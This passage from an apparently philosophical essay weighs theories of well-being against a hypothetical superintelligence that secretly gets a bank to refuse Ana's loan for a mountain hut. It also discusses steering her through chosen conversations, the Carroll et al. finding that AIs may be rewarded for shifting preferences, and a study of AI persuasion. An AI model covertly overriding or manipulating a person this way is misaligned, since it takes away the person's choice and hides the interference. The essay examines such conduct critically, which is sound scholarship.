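Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, also thinks that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, as Norlin (1995) reports in a review of her work. But she has said elsewhere that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare, on which people's good consists in getting what they want. On her view, something can be good for a person only if that person is able to care about it. Her *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) adds that it isn't enough that the person would care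 about it in some specially improved condition. The person must also be able, when thinking calmly in ordinary circumstances, to care about what they would want in that condition.

The resonance requirement gives Ana little protection against a paternalist. Life at the hut resonates with her, but so does life in her present job, because she feels the pull of security whenever she pays her bills. The requirement excludes some options but doesn't rank the rest. A superintelligence might also be better than Ana at judging what would resonate with her, since there are thousands of occupations she has never heard of and might love. The requirement would be more useful against a paternalist with one ideal for everybody, like the Puritans Mill complained of, who didn't consider whether the people living under their plans could care about the result.

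### Benefits a person does not endorse

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on paternalism) proposed a stronger connection. He separated volitional interests, which people have because they want something, from critical interests, which concern what they should want for their lives to go well. Someone who closes a deadly ski run may serve the skiers' volitional interests, since they want to enjoy skiing and go on living. A government that suppressed racist speech because the racists themselves would lead better lives without it would practise critical paternalism.

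Ronald Dworkin argued that critical paternalism defeats itself because nothing improves a person's life unless the person endorses it, a claim known as the endorsement constraint. In his example, many people love a misanthrope, but their love does little for him if he regards it as worthless. The philosopher Will Kymlicka put the constraint more bluntly: "No life goes better by being led from the outside". *How Liberal is Liberal Equality?*, a comment on the lecture in which Dworkin set out the claim, explains that it was part of his larger project of getting people to accept liberal politics because of their convictions about how to live, and not only as a compromise with neighbours who disagreed.

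Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, describes a difficulty that Thomas Hurka, a critic of Kymlicka, found in this idea, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an activity loses all its value if the person doesn't believe in it. Hurka thought this absurd. Kafka's dissatisfaction with his own extraordinary writing supports Hurka's view to some extent, though a book can be a masterpiece without having made its author's life go well. On the weak reading, endorsement adds value to an activity that may already have some. Hurka argued that only the strong reading rules out state interference for people's own good, because on the weak one a better activity without endorsement can be worth more than a worse one with it.

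A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose that, leaving aside what Ana thinks of them, her job would contribute 7 to her life and the hut 5, and that endorsing an activity multiplies its contribution by *m*. The hut with her endorsement beats the job without it when

5*m* > 7, which is the same as *m* > 1.4.

If endorsement adds only a fifth, the hut is worth 6 and the job is still better. On the strong reading, the unendorsed job contributes nothing, so the hut is better even if it is worth very little.

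But Ana hasn't rejected her job. She thinks it is a decent way to live, and that living in the hut would be better. If she endorses both, the multiplier applies to both, and the comparison is back to 7 against 5. The constraint protects people from lives they regard as worthless, but most overrides by a clever system would steer people towards their second choice.

One of three further objections in Wilkinson (2003), *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, concerns people who are seriously mistaken about their own lives. A man might see no value in his friendships because he wrongly believes that his friends mock him behind his back. It is hard to believe that the friendships do him no good until he learns the truth. Ronald Dworkin could exempt such mistakes, but then a paternalist could step in whenever someone's values rested on a false belief. Wilkinson concludes that, for certain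 important mistakes, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. The exemption would give a superintelligence very wide room to intervene, because it could probably find a false belief behind almost anyone's plans. Ana, for example, may be counting on winter company that will never come.

Wilkinson also argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. Suppose Ana loves the hut at 50, regrets it at 55 and is proud of it at 70. If her endorsement at the time counts, her later regret doesn't make the years she loved it any less good for her. If her latest endorsement counts, the value of her fifties stays undecided until she dies, and she could lose it by becoming bitter in her last month. Later judgments are not always better, either, and Wilkinson cites Parfit's example of poets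 who become worse judges of their own work as they age. A superintelligence could forecast all of Ana's opinions and still not know which one determines whether the hut was good for her.

The remaining objection is to Ronald Dworkin's main argument, which rests on integrity, or living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson replies that, in the ordinary sense of the word, other people can't directly destroy someone's integrity. Ana would lose hers by betraying her convictions, which she doesn't do when a bank turns her down. Integrity can even favour the paternalist. Ronald Dworkin considered a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a transfusion against his own convictions, and thought the man's right of autonomy entitled him to it. But if the man's good lay in living by his convictions, his doctors would serve it by refusing.

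These objections are strong against the claim that unendorsed goods are worth nothing, but they don't refute the more modest claim that forcing a life on someone who rejects it usually wastes much of what is good about it. Sládeček defends something close to this. He thinks a state may influence what people endorse, as long as it doesn't deceive or manipulate them, so that someone can later say she changed her mind because of new evidence. For example, if a community discourages girls from higher education, the state may show the girls other ways of life and press the community to change. If some of them know their options and still choose the traditional role, the state may not punish them or make their choice harder. By that standard, the system may tell Ana about one-season leases, but it may not make the hut harder to buy. He also treats coercion by the state as less legitimate than pressure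 from family and neighbours, and a system that controls bank loans is much more like a state than like a brother.

### What an ideal Ana would want

The resonance requirement and the endorsement constraint both use a person's actual attitudes, or something close to them. Many philosophers think those attitudes are too unreliable to define anyone's good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mentions a thirsty person who would no longer want the glass in front of him if he knew it held poison. Loeb adds that his own wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

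Full-information theories extend this to a person's whole good. In Norlin's summary, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the various ways her life might go, in imagination as well as intellect. Philosophers sometimes call this better-informed version of her an ideal self or ideal adviser. Railton's formula, which Shemmer (2011) examines in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, is that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The formula needs "want me to want it" because an informed self has no use for many things that would help the rest of us, such as a map.

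Ideal-self theories agree that Ana's good depends on her standpoint, but they hold that her good is what she would want if she were fully informed. This can favor the paternalist. Ana knows how she feels today, but she has never been fully informed, so she has no special access to what she would want if she were. Finding that out would take a vast number of facts and an accurate model of how she would respond to each of them. A superintelligence might have both, in which case it could know Ana's good better than she does.

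Rosati and Sobel both doubt that a fully informed version of a person could determine what is good for her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of the things it contains, and she would have had different loves and aversions had she chosen the other. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. One of his reasons, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), is that the limitations the theory removes from people "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

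A woman who grew up in an Amish village and knows little of the outside world experiences her life in a way that someone familiar with all the alternatives cannot. Her ideal self must know the alternatives to be fully informed, but then it can't know her life from the inside. One repair is to imagine the ideal self living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next begins, and recovering all the memories at the end. But it would then have to compare the lives using a particular set of tastes, and each remembered life comes with its own. The result may also depend on the order in which the memories return.

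More computing power would not remove this difficulty. A superintelligence might simulate Ana after ten years at the hut and Ana after ten more years in her job, and find that each was glad of the life she had led and slightly sorry for the other. Both verdicts would be accurate, and there would be no third version of Ana to choose between them. The difficulty is much smaller for a narrower question, such as whether she would still want the hut if she knew the roof leaked, because learning that needn't change her tastes. Ideal-self theories are most plausible where one missing fact would change someone's mind, and in those cases a system could simply tell the person the fact.

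Another objection is that even if the ideal Ana existed and gave one clear answer, the actual Ana could ask why she should obey. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's argument that she needn't, because the theory identifies a person with her current motivational system and so deals poorly with questions about what kind of person to become. A timid man may admire courage and want to be braver, but giving more information to the man as he is now may produce only a better-informed coward, who advises him to stay at home. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals belong to their motivational systems too, so the informed version would inherit the wish to be brave. That is a good reply for ideals a person already has, but it is weaker for someone like Ana, who may find out what she admires only by running the hut.

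Shemmer finds a problem in Railton's formula. The informed self can't want Ana to want something irrational for her to want, so there must be some way she could rationally come to want it. What the informed self could reasonably want for her is therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to her. This makes the formula an odd measure of her good, since how well a life would suit her shouldn't depend on how easily someone could explain it. The limit also gives a superintelligence that relied on Railton's formula a reason to explain itself to Ana before doing anything else.

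Theories also differ on what makes a self ideal. Some give it a fuller imagination, and others make its judgments more coherent with one another. With more imagination, Ana might picture the winter mornings at the hut and want it more, but with more coherent judgments she might notice that she has always put her friends first and give it up. The system would have to choose between these ideals before it could calculate what her ideal self would want, and it could not settle that choice from her records or a model of her behaviour.

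### Mr. R. and the source of the standard

Ben-Moshe's account of paternalism tries to say when an appeal to someone's "real" values respects the person and when it doesn't. He develops it through the case of Mr. R., which is partly based on the life of the actor Christopher Reeve. Mr. R. is 42 and has a wife and three children when a horse throws him during a competition, leaving him paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator for life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide and a clear account of his prognosis, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined exactly this kind of accident and told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition.

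An intern thinks the hospital should refuse, because trauma has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this constitutive internal paternalism, since the standard is made up of the person's own judgments under suitable conditions, meaning the judgments of either his true self (his deepest and most stable values) or his ideal self. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is practising constitutive external paternalism.

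Ben-Moshe then asks whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating. If he could, the paternalism is epistemically internal. If he could recognise it only through something like a blow to the head or a nonrational conversion, or not at all, the paternalism is epistemically external. The two questions are independent, as the table shows.

| Where the standard comes from | The person could accept it after deliberating | The person could not |
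|---|---|---|
| The person's own true or ideal self | Mr. R., if talking it through would bring him back to what he told his wife | Mr. R., if only a nonrational conversion would bring him back |
| Somewhere else, such as society | A Witness who would come to share society's view after reflection | A Witness who never would |

Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify in the top left cell, and suggests that it even counts as soft paternalism there, since it protects people from choices that are not fully their own. This greatly extends the idea of soft paternalism. Mill's man at the bridge doesn't know about the damage, whereas Mr. R. knows his situation and has full capacity. If a competent, informed choice can fail to be someone's own because it clashes with his deeper values, a system could describe many overrides as soft paternalism, which hardly anyone opposes. Ben-Moshe says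 that he has given no specific justification for using internal paternalism, and that its risks may outweigh its benefits.

The evidence about forecasting supports the intern at first. People tend to overestimate how long distress will last, and Mr. R. is making his request within days of the accident. But his earlier remark was also a forecast, made when he was a healthy rider who had never needed a ventilator. One conversation is weak evidence of a man's deepest values, and Ben-Moshe warns that core values can change, or may never have covered the decision at hand. He adds that if Mr. R. works through his first reactions over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants, and that continuing to insist otherwise would be a mistake or perhaps a bluff.

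To apply Ben-Moshe's test to Ana, we need to know where the system's standard comes from. If she had told a friend at 45 that she could never live far from the people she loved, a system that cited this would at least be appealing to her own values. Ben-Moshe would then expect whoever interferes to deliberate with her at length, and to explain to others who can hold them to account why they think she could come to agree. A secret refusal by the bank would involve neither. He is more tolerant of lesser interferences, and suggests in a footnote that hiding some opportunities from a person need not damage their ability to deliberate. This might cover burying the hut in her search results, but that seems too generous in a case like hers, since the system would be hiding what she needed to deliberate about.

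The word "could" also matters more when the other party is a superintelligence. A doctor who says that Mr. R. could come to see things differently has only a few conversations in which to change his mind. A system persuasive enough to convince almost anyone of almost anything could say the same of everyone it wanted to override, and if they later agreed, its persuasion might be the reason. Ben-Moshe's test protects people only if something separates deliberation from skilful persuasion.

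### Standards a person could never recognise

A superintelligence might claim that Ana can't understand the right standard for her life, just as a cat can't understand the point of a vaccination. This could mean that she can't follow its reasoning. Ben-Moshe sets such cases aside, and gives the example of someone who values her health but will never see that a treatment serves it because she is bad at statistics. She accepts the standard and fails to see only that the treatment meets it. The same can be true of Ana when a forecast is too complex for her to check but still bears on something she cares about.

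The claim could instead mean that she would reject the standard itself however long she reflected. Ben-Moshe says people should use this kind of paternalism cautiously even when the standard comes from the person's own ideal self, because she could not recognise its values as her own, just as she could not recognise values imposed by society. He allows that this standard may still be less foreign to her than society's because it comes from her ideal self.

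On the other theories, the claim undermines itself. If Ana could never care about a supposed good, the resonance requirement implies that it isn't good for her. If she could never endorse it, the strong endorsement constraint implies that it adds nothing to her life, and no later endorsement can make up for the interference. If her ideal self's verdicts would always seem to her like a stranger's, the problem of authority is at its worst. A defender of override who believes in such standards has to hold that something can be good for a person independently of that person's point of view.

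### Goods that count whatever anyone thinks of them

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whatever their attitude toward them. On this view, a woman whose depression has left her indifferent to her children's love is still better off for being loved. They therefore reject the claim on which the argument from standpoint depends, that a person's standpoint partly makes up their good.

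One reply is that objective theories of welfare leave out the person. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that welfare is essentially relative to the subject whose welfare it is, and that objective theories can't capture this. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, doubts that Sumner showed that subjective theories have a decisive advantage. An objectivist can point out that insulin is good for a diabetic and bad for most other people, whatever anyone thinks. The same might be true of solitude or difficult work. But insulin keeps a body going, while the resonance requirement concerns what makes a life worth having to the person living it, so people who share Railton's intuition will not find the comparison convincing.

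Objectivism would permit far more paternalism than the other theories. Ben-Moshe would have the doctors give way once Mr. R. had reflected for long enough. An objectivist who thought that life on a ventilator still contained love, conversation and the sight of his children growing up could say that it was good for him even after he had consistently asked to die for ten years. If a superintelligence applied the objectivist's list of goods, a person's knowledge of the facts, long reflection and settled refusal could all fail to count against overriding that person's choice.

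Few philosophers go so far. Wilkinson notes that several leading writers on well-being, including Parfit, Raz and Sumner, roughly favour the view that something benefits a person only if they want or enjoy it, but that wanting or enjoying it is not enough. On this hybrid view, counting blades of grass may do nothing for Rawls's mathematician even if she loves it, and making her prove theorems she has come to hate does nothing for her either. A paternalist could stop her counting without making her worse off, but could not give her a better life until she wanted one. Many goods on objective lists also depend in practice on the person's willingness, since nobody can force two people to be friends. An objectivist may also put running one's own life on the list, and blocking Ana's loan would then deprive her of one of the goods that the system was supposed to promote. An objectivist who leaves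 it out must still argue that knowing what is good for someone entitles an outsider to impose it.

A system would also need a way to know what belongs on the list. The usual evidence that friendship or knowledge is good in itself is that people who have had it still value it after reflection. A list that nobody could come to accept would lack this support, and people would have to take the system's word for it. The familiar lists have this support, but they don't show which choice is better for Ana. The hut offers achievement, a close knowledge of the mountains and the company of grateful walkers, while her job offers security and evenings with old friends. An objectivist who wanted to keep her in her job would have to claim that one way of weighing these goods is correct for her, whatever she thinks of them.

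## Predicting a choice, making it and shaping it

If there is no single correct way for Ana to weigh the hut against the job, she may have to settle the matter by choosing. Part of her good would then depend on a decision she has not yet made. This defence differs from the claim that she knows herself best, because on this view there is not yet an answer for either her or the system to find. One objection is that a superintelligence could predict what she will decide.

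### Predicting and making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran separates two ways of answering a question about one's own future. Suppose a friend asks Ana whether she will buy the hut. She can treat this as a question about a woman called Ana and look at evidence such as her savings and how many big plans she has dropped before. Or she can think about the snow, the money and the walkers, and answer by making up her mind. Moran calls the first question theoretical and the second deliberative. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, an article on the book, describes the self-knowledge he is trying to explain as immediate, authoritative and not grounded in evidence. Once Ana has decided to buy, she knows what she intends without studying herself.

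O'Brien (2003), in *Moran on Agency and Self-knowledge*, remarks that self-knowledge is both central to being a person and fragile. An example that Moran takes from Jean-Paul Sartre shows the fragility. A gambler has resolved to stop, and one evening he wonders whether he will gamble again. His record suggests that he will. But if he consults only his record, he treats his resolution as one more fact about himself, which may or may not last the night, and he is no longer resolved.

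*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) opens with a similar case. A friend who has just come into a large sum says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only making a prediction. The article distinguishes coping responsibly with a failing you expect in yourself from merely giving in to it. Ana is coping if she hires a bookkeeper because she expects to lose her receipts, but she is giving in if she says "I never go through with things, so I suppose I'll stay".

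Hieronymi (2026), in *Decision and Prediction*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Both leave you expecting to lose, but the prediction rests on ordinary evidence, such as your opponent's form, while the decision rests on whatever makes losing seem worthwhile, such as a bribe. Hieronymi argues against the idea that prediction and decision belong to different standpoints, so that a person has to switch from one to the other. If that idea is wrong, Ana can listen to a forecast while still seeing herself as a chooser.

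Some forecasts do bear on her decision. If she will probably regret buying the hut, that is a reason against buying it, which she can weigh with her other reasons. But a forecast that she will probably buy it gives her no reason either way. A system that predicts her choice with 99% accuracy answers the theoretical question of what she will do, but not the deliberative question of what to do.

Her decision can also create new interests. Once she has committed herself to the hut, a landslide that closes the path is a disaster for her, though a month earlier she would have had no stake in it. The system might foresee the commitment and therefore the interest. But its knowledge would depend on what she was going to decide, and it could not cite that decision as a reason for preventing her from carrying it out.

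### Whether a superintelligence can decide for someone

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, makes a bolder claim in the forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*. He accepts that a superintelligence might work out what people will decide better than they can, but denies that this would make the decisions its own. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, may rearrange the code for speed, but the original code's meaning still determines what the machine does. Nesov argues that, in the same way, when a perfect simulation of Ana outputs a choice, the source of that choice is Ana.

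He then imagines a superintelligence showing someone a formal proof of what they are about to do. The person can do something else, in which case the proof was wrong. Only people who defer to such proofs would act because of one. The table applies this to Ana, assuming the system has to tell her its forecast.

| How Ana reacts to a forecast | If the system says she will buy | If the system says she will stay | Forecasts that would come true |
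|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores it and buys | She buys | She buys | One |
| She does the opposite | She stays | She buys | None |
| She does what it says | She buys | She stays | Both |

In the last row, either forecast would come true if the system announced it, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy. By choosing which to announce, it chooses what Ana does. If she trusts forecasts completely, she has therefore handed it the decision, though nobody has forced her to do anything.

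The contrary Ana in the middle row is less free than she looks. She can defeat a forecast of yes or no, but not necessarily a percentage. Suppose that hearing "there is a chance *x* that you will buy" makes her less likely to buy as *x* rises, so that her real chance is 0.9 − 0.6*x*. The forecast is right when

*x* = 0.9 − 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56.

A system that announced 56% would be correct, with her contrariness already included in the figure.

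Nesov's commenters had a more serious objection. A superintelligence can control a person's choice without showing them a proof, if it can predict how the choice depends on what they see and hear, and arrange for them to see and hear whatever leads to the choice it wants. One commenter compared this to boiling a kettle. Nobody controls each exchange of heat inside the water, but it would be silly to deny that the person who lit the stove boiled it. Another granted that the decision would formally remain the person's, but said that this was not what anyone wants from free will.

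Nesov replied that when manipulation is overpowering, the person is no longer present, so whatever happens next is not their decision. A commenter asked what this "you" is, and whether someone who obeys a cult leader has also vanished, since that person could still choose to stop obeying. Nesov's reply makes the claim true by definition, because if every successful manipulation removes the person, no manipulator ever makes a person's decision. This does not make Ana any safer from manipulation.

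He also says, more usefully, that a simulator which considers only someone's response to one contrived input has not observed their behaviour as a whole. Suppose the system simulates 1,000 ordinary conversations that Ana might have about the hut this month, with people such as her brother, her bank and a former hut-keeper. In 940 of them she goes on to buy. In the other 60 she stays, usually because somebody happens to mention her friends on a day when she is tired. The system then arranges one of the 60. Ana has heard nothing false, and she has made up her own mind. But the whole set of conversations shows what she would do if nobody steered her, and the system has used that knowledge to get her to do the opposite.

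Nesov is right that predicting a decision is not making it, and his commenters are right that a superintelligence could still determine what people do. Both points can apply to Ana. The 60 conversations also show that an influence can take over a decision without lying, threatening or removing an option. Most definitions of override would not cover such cases.

This standard has its own difficulty, because helpful friends select inputs too. One commenter imagined a superintelligence that wanted to find someone a good spouse and arranged for a suitable person's self-driving car to bump theirs when both were in the right mood. The commenter counted this as help, a fancier version of seating two people together at dinner. Unlike Ana, neither driver has a settled choice that the system means to undo.

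### Ideals that depend on the route

Someone who defends overriding Ana's choice could appeal to what she would want after learning and reflecting more, instead of predicting what she will actually decide. Under such ideal-self theories, it is hard to compare very different lives. The theories also need an account of how a person is improved, because different ways of improving the same person may have different results, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021).

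Idealisation, as he calls the improvement, is easy to define for a simple machine with one goal written into it, since anyone can make the machine cleverer and check that the goal has stayed the same. People have a confused mix of wishes, habits and second thoughts instead of a single written goal, and idealisation is supposed to make that mix coherent. It can't be required to leave a person's values unchanged, because on an ideal-self theory their values are whatever idealisation produces.

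The order of events matters in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines meeting someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, moving to Delaware with her, and ending up reading Seneca among libertarians. Order may matter for an ideal Ana too. If she reads the memoirs of a contented hermit and then nurses a dying friend, she may see in the friend's last months what the hermit left out. If she nurses the friend first, the memoirs may come as a relief. She learns the same things either way, and full information gives no reason to prefer one order over the other.

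It may not even be clear which steps count as learning. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel, free of factual errors, turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist discovers that it would do the same to him. He might think the book would brainwash him or show him something he has been missing, and he knows that he would believe the second after reading it. Knowing this does not settle whether the idealised version of him should have read the book.

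Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right process and finds problems with each. The first is to find a process that is best for everybody, but this again requires choosing between more imagination and more coherence. The second is to use the process the person favours now, but people may be undecided or favour a process that would lock in their mistakes. The third is to use the process the improved person would favour, but this test is too easy to satisfy, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they understood what matters.

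Carlsmith accepts that the many possible versions of a person might still agree about a lot. Hardly any version of himself, for example, would want to spend its life eating bricks. Most ideal Anas would likewise refuse a hut in the path of an avalanche, and a system could convey their view by telling her about the avalanche. They may disagree about whether she should choose a sound hut or a decent job, and a system that reported one of them as the true Ana would be presenting its own selection as a fact about her. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves by choosing, and that they would not be bound by an ideal self even if there were a single agreed one. He admits that he has not worked out how a choice with no standard to meet can be better than an arbitrary one.

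### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, set out the best-known proposal for building idealisation into an AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

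Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity as a whole would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He meant this as a starting point from which humanity could choose a different arrangement, and he warned that his essay would soon be out of date.

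He names three quantities that limit how far anyone should trust an extrapolation, and calls them provisional. All three apply to Ana:

- Spread is unpredictability. The system gives her a 10% chance of being glad, and cannot say whether she is in that tenth.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Ana might miss her friends at the hut and long for the hut in her office.
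- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as he looked inside. Ana has heard the forecast and still disagrees.

Yudkowsky says that where people's future depends on decisions they have not yet made, the system should leave options open and wait for them. That favours leaving Ana alone. But he would also give people's wiser future selves more power to forbid than to command, so their warning that people will predictably regret something should carry great weight, and their instruction to do some incomprehensible good thing should carry little. A defender of override would say that the system is only passing on such a warning. But keeping Ana in her job also steers her into one particular life, which she has not agreed is better.

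His view on individuals is less clear. He thinks that between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling. He does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explained why Fred's wish was deadly, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, would be little better than a murderer. He also suggests that humanity's volition should choose a small set of background rules that people can understand, and should not optimise every detail of individual lives. Secretly managing Ana's loan would be optimising such a detail.

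### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

So far the argument has assumed that Ana understands her options. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's largest choices, people do not. An experience is epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, as with the first taste of a strange fruit. It is personally transformative if it also changes what the person cares about. Paul's examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Someone making such a choice cannot imagine how it will feel or assume that she will keep her present preferences afterwards. Paul suggests that she may have to choose partly to find out who she will become.

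A superintelligence could help with the first half of the problem in a way no earlier adviser could. It could study everyone who has left a city job for the mountains, pick out the hundred most like Ana, and tell her how their lives went. Even if she couldn't imagine a fifth winter alone, she could learn that most people like her found it the worst, and that those who had a dog minded it less. She would learn even more by spending a season in a rented hut.

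The second half is harder, because the hut-keepers judge the hut by preferences they acquired there. Suppose 80 of the hundred are glad they went, and 80 of a hundred similar people who did not go are glad they didn't. Even if both figures were exact, Ana would still have to decide which group's outlook she wanted to acquire. Paul also worries about people who set aside their own view of their lives and simply follow the averages, though this worry is less pressing for people who treat the averages as one consideration among others.

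The data provides the strongest reply to Paul when the two groups disagree sharply. If 95 of the hundred hut-keepers said they wished they had never gone, judging by both the standards they held before leaving and their new ones, Ana would have strong evidence against the hut without needing to know what it was like.

### Paternalism on behalf of a later self

When people's values change, a paternalist can claim to act on behalf of the person they will become. Davies (2017) defends this idea in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* without assuming that anyone is mistaken about their own good. His main example is a woman who cares so much about her youth that she saves nothing and ignores her health. She knows this will leave her poor and sick in old age and thinks it is a good choice, but when she is old she thinks it was a terrible one.

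Davies calls such a change an evaluative shift and distinguishes it from ordinary regret. Someone who takes a reasonable risk and loses may be sorry about the result but still stand by the values that led them to take it. After an evaluative shift, the person rejects those values too.

Davies argues that the shift weakens three objections to paternalism. The objection that paternalists are arrogant about what others value assumes that people know their own values best, but the young woman has no inside view of the values she will hold at 75. The objection that people fare better when they live as they see fit also counts against letting her choose now, since that would leave her older self unable to do so. The objection that paternalism is disrespectful is weaker because the paternalist does not call her judgment defective, and only refuses to ignore one of her two judgments. Society could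 let her spend the money and rescue her later, but Davies thinks others may choose prevention when rescue would cost them much more.

He admits that certainty about such a change is rare, and extends the argument to cases of serious risk. A superintelligence could make near-certainty common, so his argument would justify far more interference than he had in mind. Two of his limits still protect Ana. He would not stop someone from getting a tattoo that she will come to despise, because it is unlikely to prevent her from living by her new values. And he thinks the case for stepping in is clearest when someone is likely to fall below some decent minimum. If Ana's values change, she can sell the hut and go back to her friends. The system has also forecast only regret, which might be just disappointment that a fair gamble failed.

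More fundamentally, the young woman will grow old whether or not anyone makes her save, so her later values are, in outline, independent of the paternalist. Ana's later values would depend on whether she ends up with the hut or the job, so a system that chose between them for her would also be choosing the values by which she later judges her life.

Thaler and Sunstein said that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. When a nudge changes people's preferences, this standard leaves open whether to use their judgment from before or after the nudge. For example, enrolling someone in a pension by default may lead them to like saving, which may later seem to justify the default. Paul and Sunstein examine this problem in *As Judged by Themselves*.

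### Ana left alone and Ana blocked

In the first version of the story, the system leaves Ana alone. She buys the hut. The pipes burst in the first winter and she nearly gives up, but by 55 she knows the regular walkers by name and cannot imagine going back to an office. She is glad that nobody stopped her. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since the system had predicted that one in ten people like her would be glad.

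In the second version, the system secretly gets the bank to refuse her. She blames the refusal on bad luck and is miserable for a few months. Then her employer promotes her, she takes up choral singing, and she spends a lot of time with an old friend who has fallen ill. At 55 she tells people that the refusal was the best thing that ever happened to her, and the system counts this as a success.

The next table gives invented scores out of ten for each life, as each Ana would rate it.

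| Who is judging | Life at the hut | Life in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 50, before she chooses | 7 | 6 |
| Ana at 55, after five years at the hut | 7 | 4 |
| Ana at 55, after the system blocked her | 3 | 9 |

Someone who goes by Ana's preferences at the start will leave her alone. Someone who compares the scores the later Anas give their own lives will block her, because 9 is more than 7. Someone who asks only whether she will approve afterwards can do either. Comparing scores rewards a system for making people easy to please. If the system could persuade the Ana in the office to give her life a 10, the case for blocking her would seem stronger, although only her opinion of that life had changed.

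Nor is her gladness good evidence that one life really was better, supposing there is a fact about that. People tend to come to terms with what has happened to them. Say the chance that a blocked Ana ends up glad is 85% if the job was in truth better for her, and 75% if the hut was. A system that began 60% confident in the job should then move to only 63% on hearing that she is glad:

0.6 × 0.85 / (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.51 / 0.81 ≈ 0.63.

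If she were still unhappy, its confidence should fall to 47%. Lasting resentment would tell it more than thanks.

Ana could learn the truth and be grateful for the friend's last years but furious about the bank, just as the Jehovah's Witness might be glad to be alive and still think the surgeon wronged her. Even if Ana forgave the system after careful thought, that would not show that it had been right to act without her forgiveness, and the system would have chosen when and how to tell her.

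*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines a well-meaning AI that makes so many decisions for people that it holds the whole species in a kind of guardianship. Krook notes that defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. The example doesn't support Krook's assumption that no reward could ever compensate for lost autonomy, but it does show why a guardian should not be the one to infer consent from contentment.

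In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Preferences* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues point out that standard methods of training an AI to satisfy people's preferences treat those preferences as fixed. If the AI can change them, training may reward it for doing so, because people are easier to satisfy once their tastes have shifted towards what it offers. The paper models preferences as something the AI's actions can alter, and compares eight definitions of serving a person, including judging the AI by the person's initial preferences and by their final ones. Each definition either permitted influence that people would not want or made the AI too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a simple solution.

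### When advice is hard to resist

Defenders of Ana's choice usually say that the system may advise her and argue with her, but may not block, deceive or secretly redirect her. This assumes that she can hear an argument and reject it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, that tested how far AI has already surpassed people at persuasion.

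In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many more points each group shifted participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

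| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

About eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive, even though they could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

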